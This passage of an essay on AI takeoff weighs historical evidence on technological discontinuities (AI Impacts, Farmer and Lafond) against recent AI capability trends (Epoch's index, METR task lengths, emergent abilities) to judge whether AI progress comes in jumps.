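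| An AI that matches people at every skill will far exceed them at some | People can use partial AI before then, as drivers use computers to navigate | Stages |
| Passing human ability may matter more than any other step | People differ widely in skill, and AI will pass them at different times on different tasks | Stages |
| AI will improve AI | Feedback loops are common but rarely fast or lasting enough to dominate | Drift |

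AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing, though it left the question open. To be persuaded by the argument from feedback, it would want evidence of an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models that predict very fast growth. To be persuaded by the argument from a single algorithm, it would want strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

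A leap isn't necessarily very unlikely just because no single argument for it is convincing. If each of the eleven arguments independently had a 3 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 28 percent. AI Impacts gave no such probabilities, and several of the arguments overlap, so the real chance could be much lower. But weak arguments together can still justify more preparation than any one of them would alone.

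Yudkowsky made a related complaint about Christiano's essay. It treats smooth progress as the default and requires each argument for a leap to overcome that default. He thought somebody could write the opposite essay, with a fast takeoff as the default. This complaint is weaker against AI Impacts, which bases its default on a search for past discontinuities. However, AI Impacts had not examined recent AI closely, and its review was already online by March 2018. It said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI had produced even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had previously worked to improve.

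Bensinger doubts that a rate for all technologies is relevant once we know the technology is something like a new human mind. He says using it is like walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, so he would rather study how minds work than count past technologies such as steam engines and telescopes.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, would start from the general rate and adjust it. If one technology in twenty had an immediate large impact, he would begin at about 5 percent for the next one. Learning that a bomb used entirely new physics would raise his estimate. For example, if new physics were ten times as common among technologies that have such an impact as among those that don't, his estimate would rise from 5 to about 34 percent. Shah saw no comparable reason to raise his estimate for AI,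 because he didn't regard the human brain as different in kind from an artificial neural network.

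## What does the history of technology show?

Shah's approach needs a count of how often past technologies have jumped. The most detailed count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until April 2020). The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate, they collected historical figures on something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day. Because they deliberately picked trends that might contain large jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

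### Turning a jump into years

For each trend, the researchers decided how fast it had been moving and calculated the level it would have reached at that rate by the date of a new record. If the record exceeded that level, they converted the difference into years of progress at the old rate.

One example is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest known temperature at which a material superconducts had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. It was around 30 K in 1986, and in 1987 a ceramic called YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> raised it to just over 90 K. At the earlier rate, that gain of about 60 K would have taken 146 years instead of one, so the record came about 145 years early. AI Impacts gives a figure of 140 years, which corresponds to a gain of 58 K.

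Progress then sped up to 5.7 K a year. Measured against that rate, the same gain would have come less than ten years early and would not have counted as a discontinuity. One reader objected that defining a jump by a fixed number of years of progress makes jumps hard to find in fast-moving fields. A hundred-year jump means getting 2.7 times better at once for a technology that improves 1 percent a year, but about a quadrillion times better for one that doubles every two years.

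The result also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. On a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing hyperbolically, along a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

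AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth more. It also makes a subjective judgement about whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation. For example, AI Impacts didn't count the jumps in book production in western Europe as robust, because the figures come only every fifty or a hundred years and are noisy enough that they are sometimes a century ahead of the best-fitting curve.

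### The results

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust discontinuities. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile and the 1987 superconductor. There are more discontinuities than events because one event can break several records. The transatlantic flight, for instance, set a record for carrying passengers and another for carrying weapons.

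The reported number of trends also varies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update by one of the investigation's main authors, gives 37 trends at the start and 38 in the summary, without explaining the difference. Several people had contributed to the investigation since at least 2015, and Grace expected many small corrections, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

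Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This weakens AI Impacts' earlier judgement, made before it finished the investigation, that they are rare in technology generally.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, write that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance, and that missing data can make fast progress look like a jump. If a machine gets 40 percent better every year and five years of records are lost, the next surviving record is more than five times as good as the last. AI Impacts corrects for missing years, but the correction works only if its estimated rate of progress is right. It found two jumps in cotton gins before Whitney's, each equal to over a thousand years of progress at the previous rate,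 but suspects that they reflect how little is known about early machines.

AI Impacts found more jumps in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the product's purpose or its value for money. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends had 0.7. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on things people try hard to improve, but the evidence isn't strong. Only three trends measured value for money. None of them jumped, but Grace notes that the data were too poor to reveal every jump.

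Some of the jumps came from gradual progress in something else. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached in about 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane had the range until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the liners. Speed and range had both improved gradually, but the record for crossing the ocean jumped. Grace thinks someone who watched rockets get faster could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. A jump in the record therefore doesn't show that the underlying process jumped, or that the jump was impossible to forecast.

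### The bomb and the accelerator

Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosive power had kept doubling every 500 years, it would have taken another 5,600 years to reach that level. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A straight line through the two pre-1945 figures would make it three million years, so the exact number means little, but the jump is enormous on either curve.

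Rick Korzekwa, another of the investigation's main authors, thinks the physics of a chain reaction does not fully explain why usable bombs arrived so suddenly. The United States also had to scale up its production of uranium and plutonium, which was slow and very expensive. Anyone able to watch the stockpile would have seen the bomb coming. A commenter replied that what mattered was the energy available from nuclear reactions, about a million times as much per unit of mass as from chemical explosives. Even the crude, inefficient bomb dropped on Hiroshima was far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

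The barrier model allows both points to be true. Enriched uranium stays enriched, so the stockpile was a ratchet, and the engineers could cross the barrier in small steps. But they couldn't make a weapon until they had enough material for a chain reaction, so people outside the project saw a jump.

The American government also had to pay for the steps toward a nuclear bomb in advance, because a half-finished bomb would not have been useful. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* dates physicists' general belief that a bomb was possible to about 1939. Within a few years the government was paying for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

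Nuclear weapons brought a clear jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people care more about cost-effectiveness, so they had already searched harder for ways to improve it.

A commenter objected that this kind of reasoning can't fail, because anyone who tries enough measures will find one that progressed smoothly. The objection is fair when someone picks the measure afterwards, but weaker when the measure was obviously important beforehand, as cost was. For governments after 1945, however, the decisive fact was that one aeroplane could destroy a city.

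Particle accelerators, which smash particles together at high speed, are a contrasting case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) examines the energy of the particles, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how close to the speed of light a particle travels. None of these had a discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

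The record of accelerator energies covers about 80 years. AI Impacts found an average of one large robust discontinuity per thousand years of a trend, and at that rate there would be a 92 percent chance of seeing none in 80 years. The accelerators show that a technology at the edge of physics can advance smoothly, but a single record like this is weak evidence about the rate of large jumps. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, also had no substantial discontinuities.

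### A quarter of technologies?

In the discussion of Shah's exchange with Yudkowsky and the others, a commenter thought 5 percent was far too low. The commenter had earlier gone through about 50 technologies, meant as a roughly random sample, and judged whether each had plausibly had a discontinuity and how big it was. Nineteen got a "yes" and twelve a "maybe". Twelve of the possible discontinuities were "big", which makes 24 percent:

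- aviation, spaceflight, rockets and nuclear technology
- printing, radio, radar and the transistor
- petroleum, aluminium, the car and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA

This sample avoids AI Impacts' habit of looking where jumps seemed likely. But the commenter gave short reasons instead of measuring trends, and several of the reasons are weak. Shah pointed out that petroleum use would rise suddenly whenever it replaced something worse, even if people's ability to heat their homes improved smoothly. Few people had tried to speed up car production before Henry Ford, because cars had only just become commercially viable. Another reader noted that the cost of computation kept falling at almost the same rate when the modern type of transistor appeared in 1959.

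Shah was more willing to accept nuclear technology, spaceflight and printing, and thought rockets and aluminium might qualify. Those five would still make up 10 percent of the sample, twice the figure the commenter was disputing.

He thought 24 percent was a reasonable chance for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but too high for one just as AI reaches human level. A 24 percent chance spread evenly over a century gives a chance of under 3 percent in any particular decade. He would go lower still for AI, partly because many people have worked on it for decades.

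### Per trend, per year, per threshold

AI Impacts' figures vary just as much with the unit used. A large robust discontinuity occurred in 32 percent of its trends, but the average rate was only about 0.1 percent a year, which would imply about a 2 percent chance over twenty years. Yet such discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

An invented example shows that these figures are consistent. Suppose a record rises by 1 unit a year for 860 years and also jumps 140 units at once in one of those years. The jump occurs in about 0.1 percent of the years but covers 14 percent of the 1,000-unit rise, so there is a 14 percent chance that it carries the record across a threshold chosen at random within that range.

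The yearly rate is therefore the right figure for estimating whether a jump will happen by 2030. Estimating whether AI will cross a given threshold by a jump, whenever that happens, requires the share of progress that comes from jumps instead. Shah's discount for a specific moment is too steep if he applies it to the threshold question, because a large jump crosses many thresholds at once.

Measured on a log scale, the share was 16 percent, not far above the 10 percent that Christiano guessed for jumps on problems people care about. AI Impacts' figure would be too low because it counts only large, robust jumps, but it also comes from trends chosen because they might jump, which would push it up, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

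Even the yearly rate of jumps depends on how one averages. If one trend has a single jump in 50 years and another has none in 4,950, the average of their rates is 1 percent a year, but pooling their years gives one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02 percent a year. AI Impacts also reports about 0.02 percent when it pools the years of all its trends, and warns that the figure depends heavily on how many thousands of years of poor ancient data one includes.

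### Bad first versions

A record-breaking invention can be almost useless. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun could hit a city 75 miles away, but its shells carried a small payload and it wasn't accurate enough to hit a smaller target.

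Korzekwa found that the first version of a new device or ability was almost always terrible and usually had little or no practical value. This was true of many major advances, including some that had not been discontinuities. He explains that people trying to do something for the first time sacrifice everything else. The crew that flew a wartime bomber across the Atlantic needed range, and it didn't matter that the aeroplane could no longer carry bombs. The first laser worked partly because its inventor chose a simpler design than his rivals, who were aiming for something more practical.

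This supports the gradualist's expectation that a breakthrough will have limited effects at first. But Korzekwa had not checked the pattern rigorously, and his clearest exception is the nuclear bomb. The materials were so scarce, and the war so urgent, that its designers had to solve the practical problems before they tested the basic idea. People have a stronger reason to make the first attempt work when each attempt costs billions than when they can afford a useless prototype.

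A poor first version may also improve quickly. In under ten years, the yields of nuclear weapons rose from about 25 kilotons to 25 megatons, a thousandfold increase. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, the drift often changes along with the jump, and a forecaster who adds one jump to an unchanged trend will underestimate what follows.

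The faster progress doesn't always last. The superconductor record did not change for 27 years after 1988, according to AI Impacts, and after the Egyptian pyramids nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Costs as a random walk

The best evidence for the diffusion side comes from the cost of making things. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Their model contains drift and diffusion but no jumps:

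y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n<sub>t</sub> is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution. Each technology has its own drift and noise level, but all follow the same equation.

To test it, Farmer and Lafond pretended to stand at each past date in turn. They estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. If the model is right, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated noise variance, should be:

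(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In this formula, m is the number of yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate the noise as well. When m is 5 and τ is 20, the two terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the error comes from not knowing the drift. The earlier diffusion model has the same weakness.

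The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond fixed this by letting shocks carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The forecasts then fitted well at nearly all horizons. The improved model is no longer a Lévy process, because its movements in different years are not independent, but it still has no jumps.

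Some technologies did change course abruptly. The forecast errors include those breaks, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Where the long-range forecasts were biased at all, progress was slightly slower than predicted, whereas frequent upward jumps would have made it faster. For solar panels, whose cost had fallen about 10 percent a year since 1980, the method gave a 5 percent chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

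Measuring progress against production instead of time leaves most of the surprises in place. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time trends with those based on Wright's law, which relates falling costs to the total number of units made. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but their test could easily have missed them. They estimated the noise from five changes. That estimate is so rough that the model already predicts some very large errors, which makes a few real jumps hard to notice. Their simulations show that heavy-tailed shocks would mainly enlarge errors in short-range forecasts. In the real data, errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than the improved model predicted, but they stayed within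 its margin of error, so they are only weak evidence of heavy tails.

Their model would produce a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition more often in slow, noisy trends. For solar panels, the fall in costs in a single year would have to exceed the expected fall by ten years' worth of progress. That is almost seven standard deviations, which the basic model would produce less than once in ten billion years. Aluminium improved by only 2 percent a year, with noise of 8 percent, so a ten-year jump is 2.5 standard deviations and would occur about once in 160 years. Ordinary diffusion could therefore explain some of AI Impacts' smaller discontinuities in slow, noisy trends, but not the large, robust ones.

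The two collections disagree partly because they contain different things. Farmer and Lafond chose data mainly for availability and dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which ones to drop. More importantly, a cost record can begin only once somebody is making the product. Their solar series starts in 1980, 22 years after solar cells first powered a satellite. The telegraph and the atomic bomb are on AI Impacts' list because they did something for the first time, which a series of yearly costs leaves out. Farmer and Lafond's results are therefore a good guide to takeoff if improved versions of existing AI products cross the threshold, but a poor one if crossing it takes a new kind of system.

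## Has AI progress so far come in jumps?

AI developers release improved versions of their products every few weeks. Farmer and Lafond's method predicts this kind of progress well. But OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 was a change in approach, because these models work through a problem at length before they answer. If AI progress has jumped in the last few years, the jump most likely came with these models.

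### Two large steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In its data of 1 September 2026, the record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record rose in 17 steps, one for each model that scored higher than all earlier ones. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, raised it by 6.6 and 6.0 points, together 35 percent of the rise.

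A record that comes after a longer wait should bring a larger gain. Epoch's trend is 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models, so we can compare some of the gains with what each trend predicts for the time since the previous record.

| New record | Days since the last record | Rise | Expected at 6 points a year | Expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
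| Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| o1-mini | 84 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The steps to o1-mini and o1 are well above even the faster trend. They are the only two of the 17 steps where Epoch's 90 percent intervals for the old and new records don't overlap. The other steps are small enough that measurement error could account for much of their variation.

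By AI Impacts' standard, though, this was not a discontinuity, because the jump would have to equal ten years of progress beyond the trend. At 6 points a year, the record would have risen 3 points in the 180 days from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. It rose 12.7 points, and the extra 9.7 are equal to about 19 months of progress. Records had risen by only about 3 points a year since GPT-4, and at that rate the two steps came nearly four years early. Ten years of progress at 6 points a year would be a jump of 60 points, far more than the entire rise since GPT-4.

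OpenAI's rivals caught up quickly, as Christiano would expect in a crowded field. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat o1-mini's score 130 days later, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 after 104 days.

GPT-4 led for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress amounts to about 2 points. Frequent releases therefore keep the steps small. If progress were kept secret for a year, the next release would show a 14-point jump even if research were no faster.

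The sizes of the steps also depend on how Epoch builds its scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different scale could rank all the models in the same order and still make the o1 steps look ordinary or much larger.

### A higher level or a faster pace?

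A jump raises capability once, while faster drift keeps adding to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and faster drift.

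In Epoch's September data, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the older one, an initial jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, faster drift had widened the gap to about 18 points, and the initial jump accounted for only a quarter of it.

We can apply the deletion test to these lines. Without the initial jump, but with the faster pace, the trend would have reached its June 2026 level about four months later. With the jump but the old pace, it would have reached that level in 2028. The test is a little artificial here, because the same change of method probably caused both the jump and the faster pace. Grace noticed a similar pattern in older technologies, where the rate of progress often changed at the same time as a jump.

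An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. This was five months before the first reasoning models, but the early date could come from the method. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a search for a single breakpoint and notes that real accelerations may be more continuous. If a fitted line can change slope but can't jump, it can represent a jump only by changing slope earlier. The trend line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the older trend line in February 2024, so a jump that September could easily produce an apparent change in slope in the spring.

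Epoch also found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well as the two lines did, so the data are consistent with a jump but don't establish one. Comparing reasoning models with others doesn't isolate a single advance either, because developers made several related changes within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and let models use more computing power for each answer. Several moderate advances in quick succession can look like one jump when a new record appears only every three months.

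The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress may have sped up mainly on tasks of that kind.

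### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

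The last of these looked like a jump, because two months earlier GPT-5.2 had managed only tasks about half as long. If the length doubles every four months, it should have grown by a factor of 1.4 in that time, to about 8.5 hours. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could have been on trend, slightly below it or far above it. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

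The interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model jumped far beyond the longest tasks, METR could tell that it was better than the others but not by how much.

METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from Claude Opus 4.6's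 12 hours to Astra's 40 would take a little over six months. OpenAI began releasing Astra seven months after Opus 4.6 came out, so no jump is needed to explain the difference, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that two models had exceeded the trends in its tests of cyber skills. These results could reflect a jump, faster drift or noise, and later models can help show which. After a single jump, later models should stay about the same distance above the old trend, but if drift has become faster, the distance should keep growing.

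These measurements may describe a narrow kind of progress. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small, biased group of people. Most of the tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents and rarely penalized mistakes. Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's results had predicted. If that difference persists, AI could stay on trend on METR's tasks and still reach a threshold in real research years later than the trend suggests.

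Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from that result, because the designs might be getting steadily closer to being useful or might not be improving at all.

METR has also tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Globaia's summary of its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. In the earlier feedback equation, progress doubles when AI contributes as much as people do, so if METR's estimate is right, the drift could still rise a great deal.

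### A few innovations or many?

An index can rise smoothly even when the methods behind it improve in jumps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of gains in training efficiency, which let a model reach the same performance with less computing power. An earlier estimate put the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

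The researchers replaced one component at a time in a small modern language model with an older version. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Small improvements partly overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies their published benefits will overestimate progress.

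They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The modern design, the Transformer, dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models. Its advantage grew with computing power:

| Comparison | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Reaching a modest level of performance | 7.9 times |
| Reaching a higher level | 29 times |
| At the computing power of 2017 | 77 times |
| At the computing power of 2023 | 352 times |

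The first two figures come from experiments and the last two from extrapolation. A better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else the researchers could account for contributed a factor of 2.6. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and the better division brings the total to 88 percent.

These shares are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the results depend on a long extrapolation. The total is also only 3,360 times, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. But even if the missing factor came entirely from small improvements, the two large improvements would still account for about 72 percent of the full gain.

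This is far above Christiano's guess that about 10 percent of progress comes from big jumps, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because this one excludes growth in the computing power used for training. Developers increased that computing power by a factor of about ten million over roughly the same period. If we include that growth, the Transformer's share falls to about a quarter of the total.

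Whether the Transformer was a discontinuity depends on the trend we compare it with. At the earlier estimate's average rate of 2.8 times a year, a 77-fold gain would take about four years. At the rate of the small improvements alone, which added a factor of 2.6 in eleven years, it would take fifty. The average rate understates the jump because it already includes the Transformer. The rate for small improvements is too low because it leaves out gains the researchers could not explain.

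Much of the Transformer's benefit also arrived gradually, as developers gave it more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough computing power to use them. Suppose algorithms became 100 times better overnight. If computing power grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for notable models, capability would take more than three years to catch up, and the jump in algorithms would appear as ordinary drift on a graph of results.

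This makes such jumps harder to notice early. A method that matters a lot at a large scale may look like a modest improvement in a small experiment, or even make results worse. *takes on takeoff*, a forum post about sources of discontinuity, describes techniques that fail at small scales and start to work at larger ones. Many people may have already tried the idea, so the breakthrough doesn't require a secret idea, but it is hard to tell which of the many failed ideas will work at a larger scale.

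Other evidence favours many small gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's 2013 study of several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulations, where algorithms tended to improve in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, an average reduction of roughly 4 percent per step.

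The contest holds the task and the scale fixed and lets people build on the current record, so improvements accumulate easily. It also excludes gains that appear only in large models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these gains account for most of the progress. The two results are therefore compatible, and the larger scale is more relevant to takeoff.

Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as using ten times more computing power in training, though it also made them more expensive to use. Given the growth in computing power and the earlier estimate of efficiency gains, a tenfold improvement takes about eleven months. This roughly matches the nine-month jump between Epoch's two trend lines, and both methods suggest that reasoning initially brought progress forward by months rather than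 decades.

### When the score jumps

The size of a jump also depends on the unit used to measure it. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Its typical score was nearly three times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought that number meant little, and wanted to know how many more frames the older method would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit. One outside estimate was that the older method would need about four times as many frames.

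Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what the latest gain showed. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold, twofold and fourfold in three successive years, so the gain was not astonishing, especially as few people were competing on that measure. Yudkowsky replied that the first AGI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano acknowledged that his view assumed transformative AI would come from mainstream research, with more people working on it than worked on language models in 2021. The reasoning models fit that assumption, since they came from a leading company in a very crowded field.

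An all-or-nothing score can also create a jump, as in the earlier example of a job with 20 steps. This table uses a task with 50 steps that must all be correct, and also shows the length of task that a model could finish half the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on the 50-step task | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
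| 97% | 22% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

If the error rate halves every four months, reliability goes from 90 to 99 percent in just over a year, and success on the task goes from 0.5 to 61 percent. The task length in the last column doubles about every four months, as on METR's graph. The same steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on a test of long tasks and like a straight line on a log graph of task length.

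In real tasks, mistakes tend to cluster, and an AI can sometimes correct them. Correction can make the rise in success even steeper. If a model gets 90 percent of steps right and learns to correct half of its mistakes, its success rate rises from 0.5 to 8 percent, even though it still makes as many mistakes as before.

On most tests, scores rise steeply over some range of general capability. Epoch AI models the expected score on each test as an S-shaped curve against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and on the steepest curves a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. If a test's score rises from 10 to 90 percent over 7 points of the index, a field that gains 14 points a year will make that rise in six months. If the rise takes 28 points, the field will need two years.

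Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had one of the fastest rises of 2026. Its interactive puzzles require the player to discover the rules, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent at its release in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in September. If these were success rates on 50-step tasks, reliability per step would have risen from 90 percent to 97.6 percent and then 99.1 percent. This calculation shows that scores can rise this steeply without a jump in the underlying ability. It doesn't explain the actual scores, because ARC-AGI-3 is not a set of 50-step tasks.

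The software around a model can also change its score. Astra scored 63 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a version that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The higher September score is 70 points above the July score, but more than half of that rise comes from switching software.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about what happens as language models get larger. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. They gave examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

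Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a model must get every digit of a sum right, an answer with four of five digits correct gets no credit. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

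This supports the gradualist view of how models improve, but the sharp rises still matter, because someone who asks an AI for a sum has little use for an answer with four correct digits out of five. A smoother score helps a forecaster only if it shows how close the model is to getting the whole answer right.

Some abilities may still appear abruptly no matter how they are scored. *takes on takeoff* distinguishes a model that passes a threshold while working much as before from one that starts to solve problems by a different internal process. Smooth test scores would not rule out a change in process.

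Later work suggests that part of the apparent jump is luck. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. On some tasks, such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data, some runs learned a method that worked and others failed, with few results in between. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

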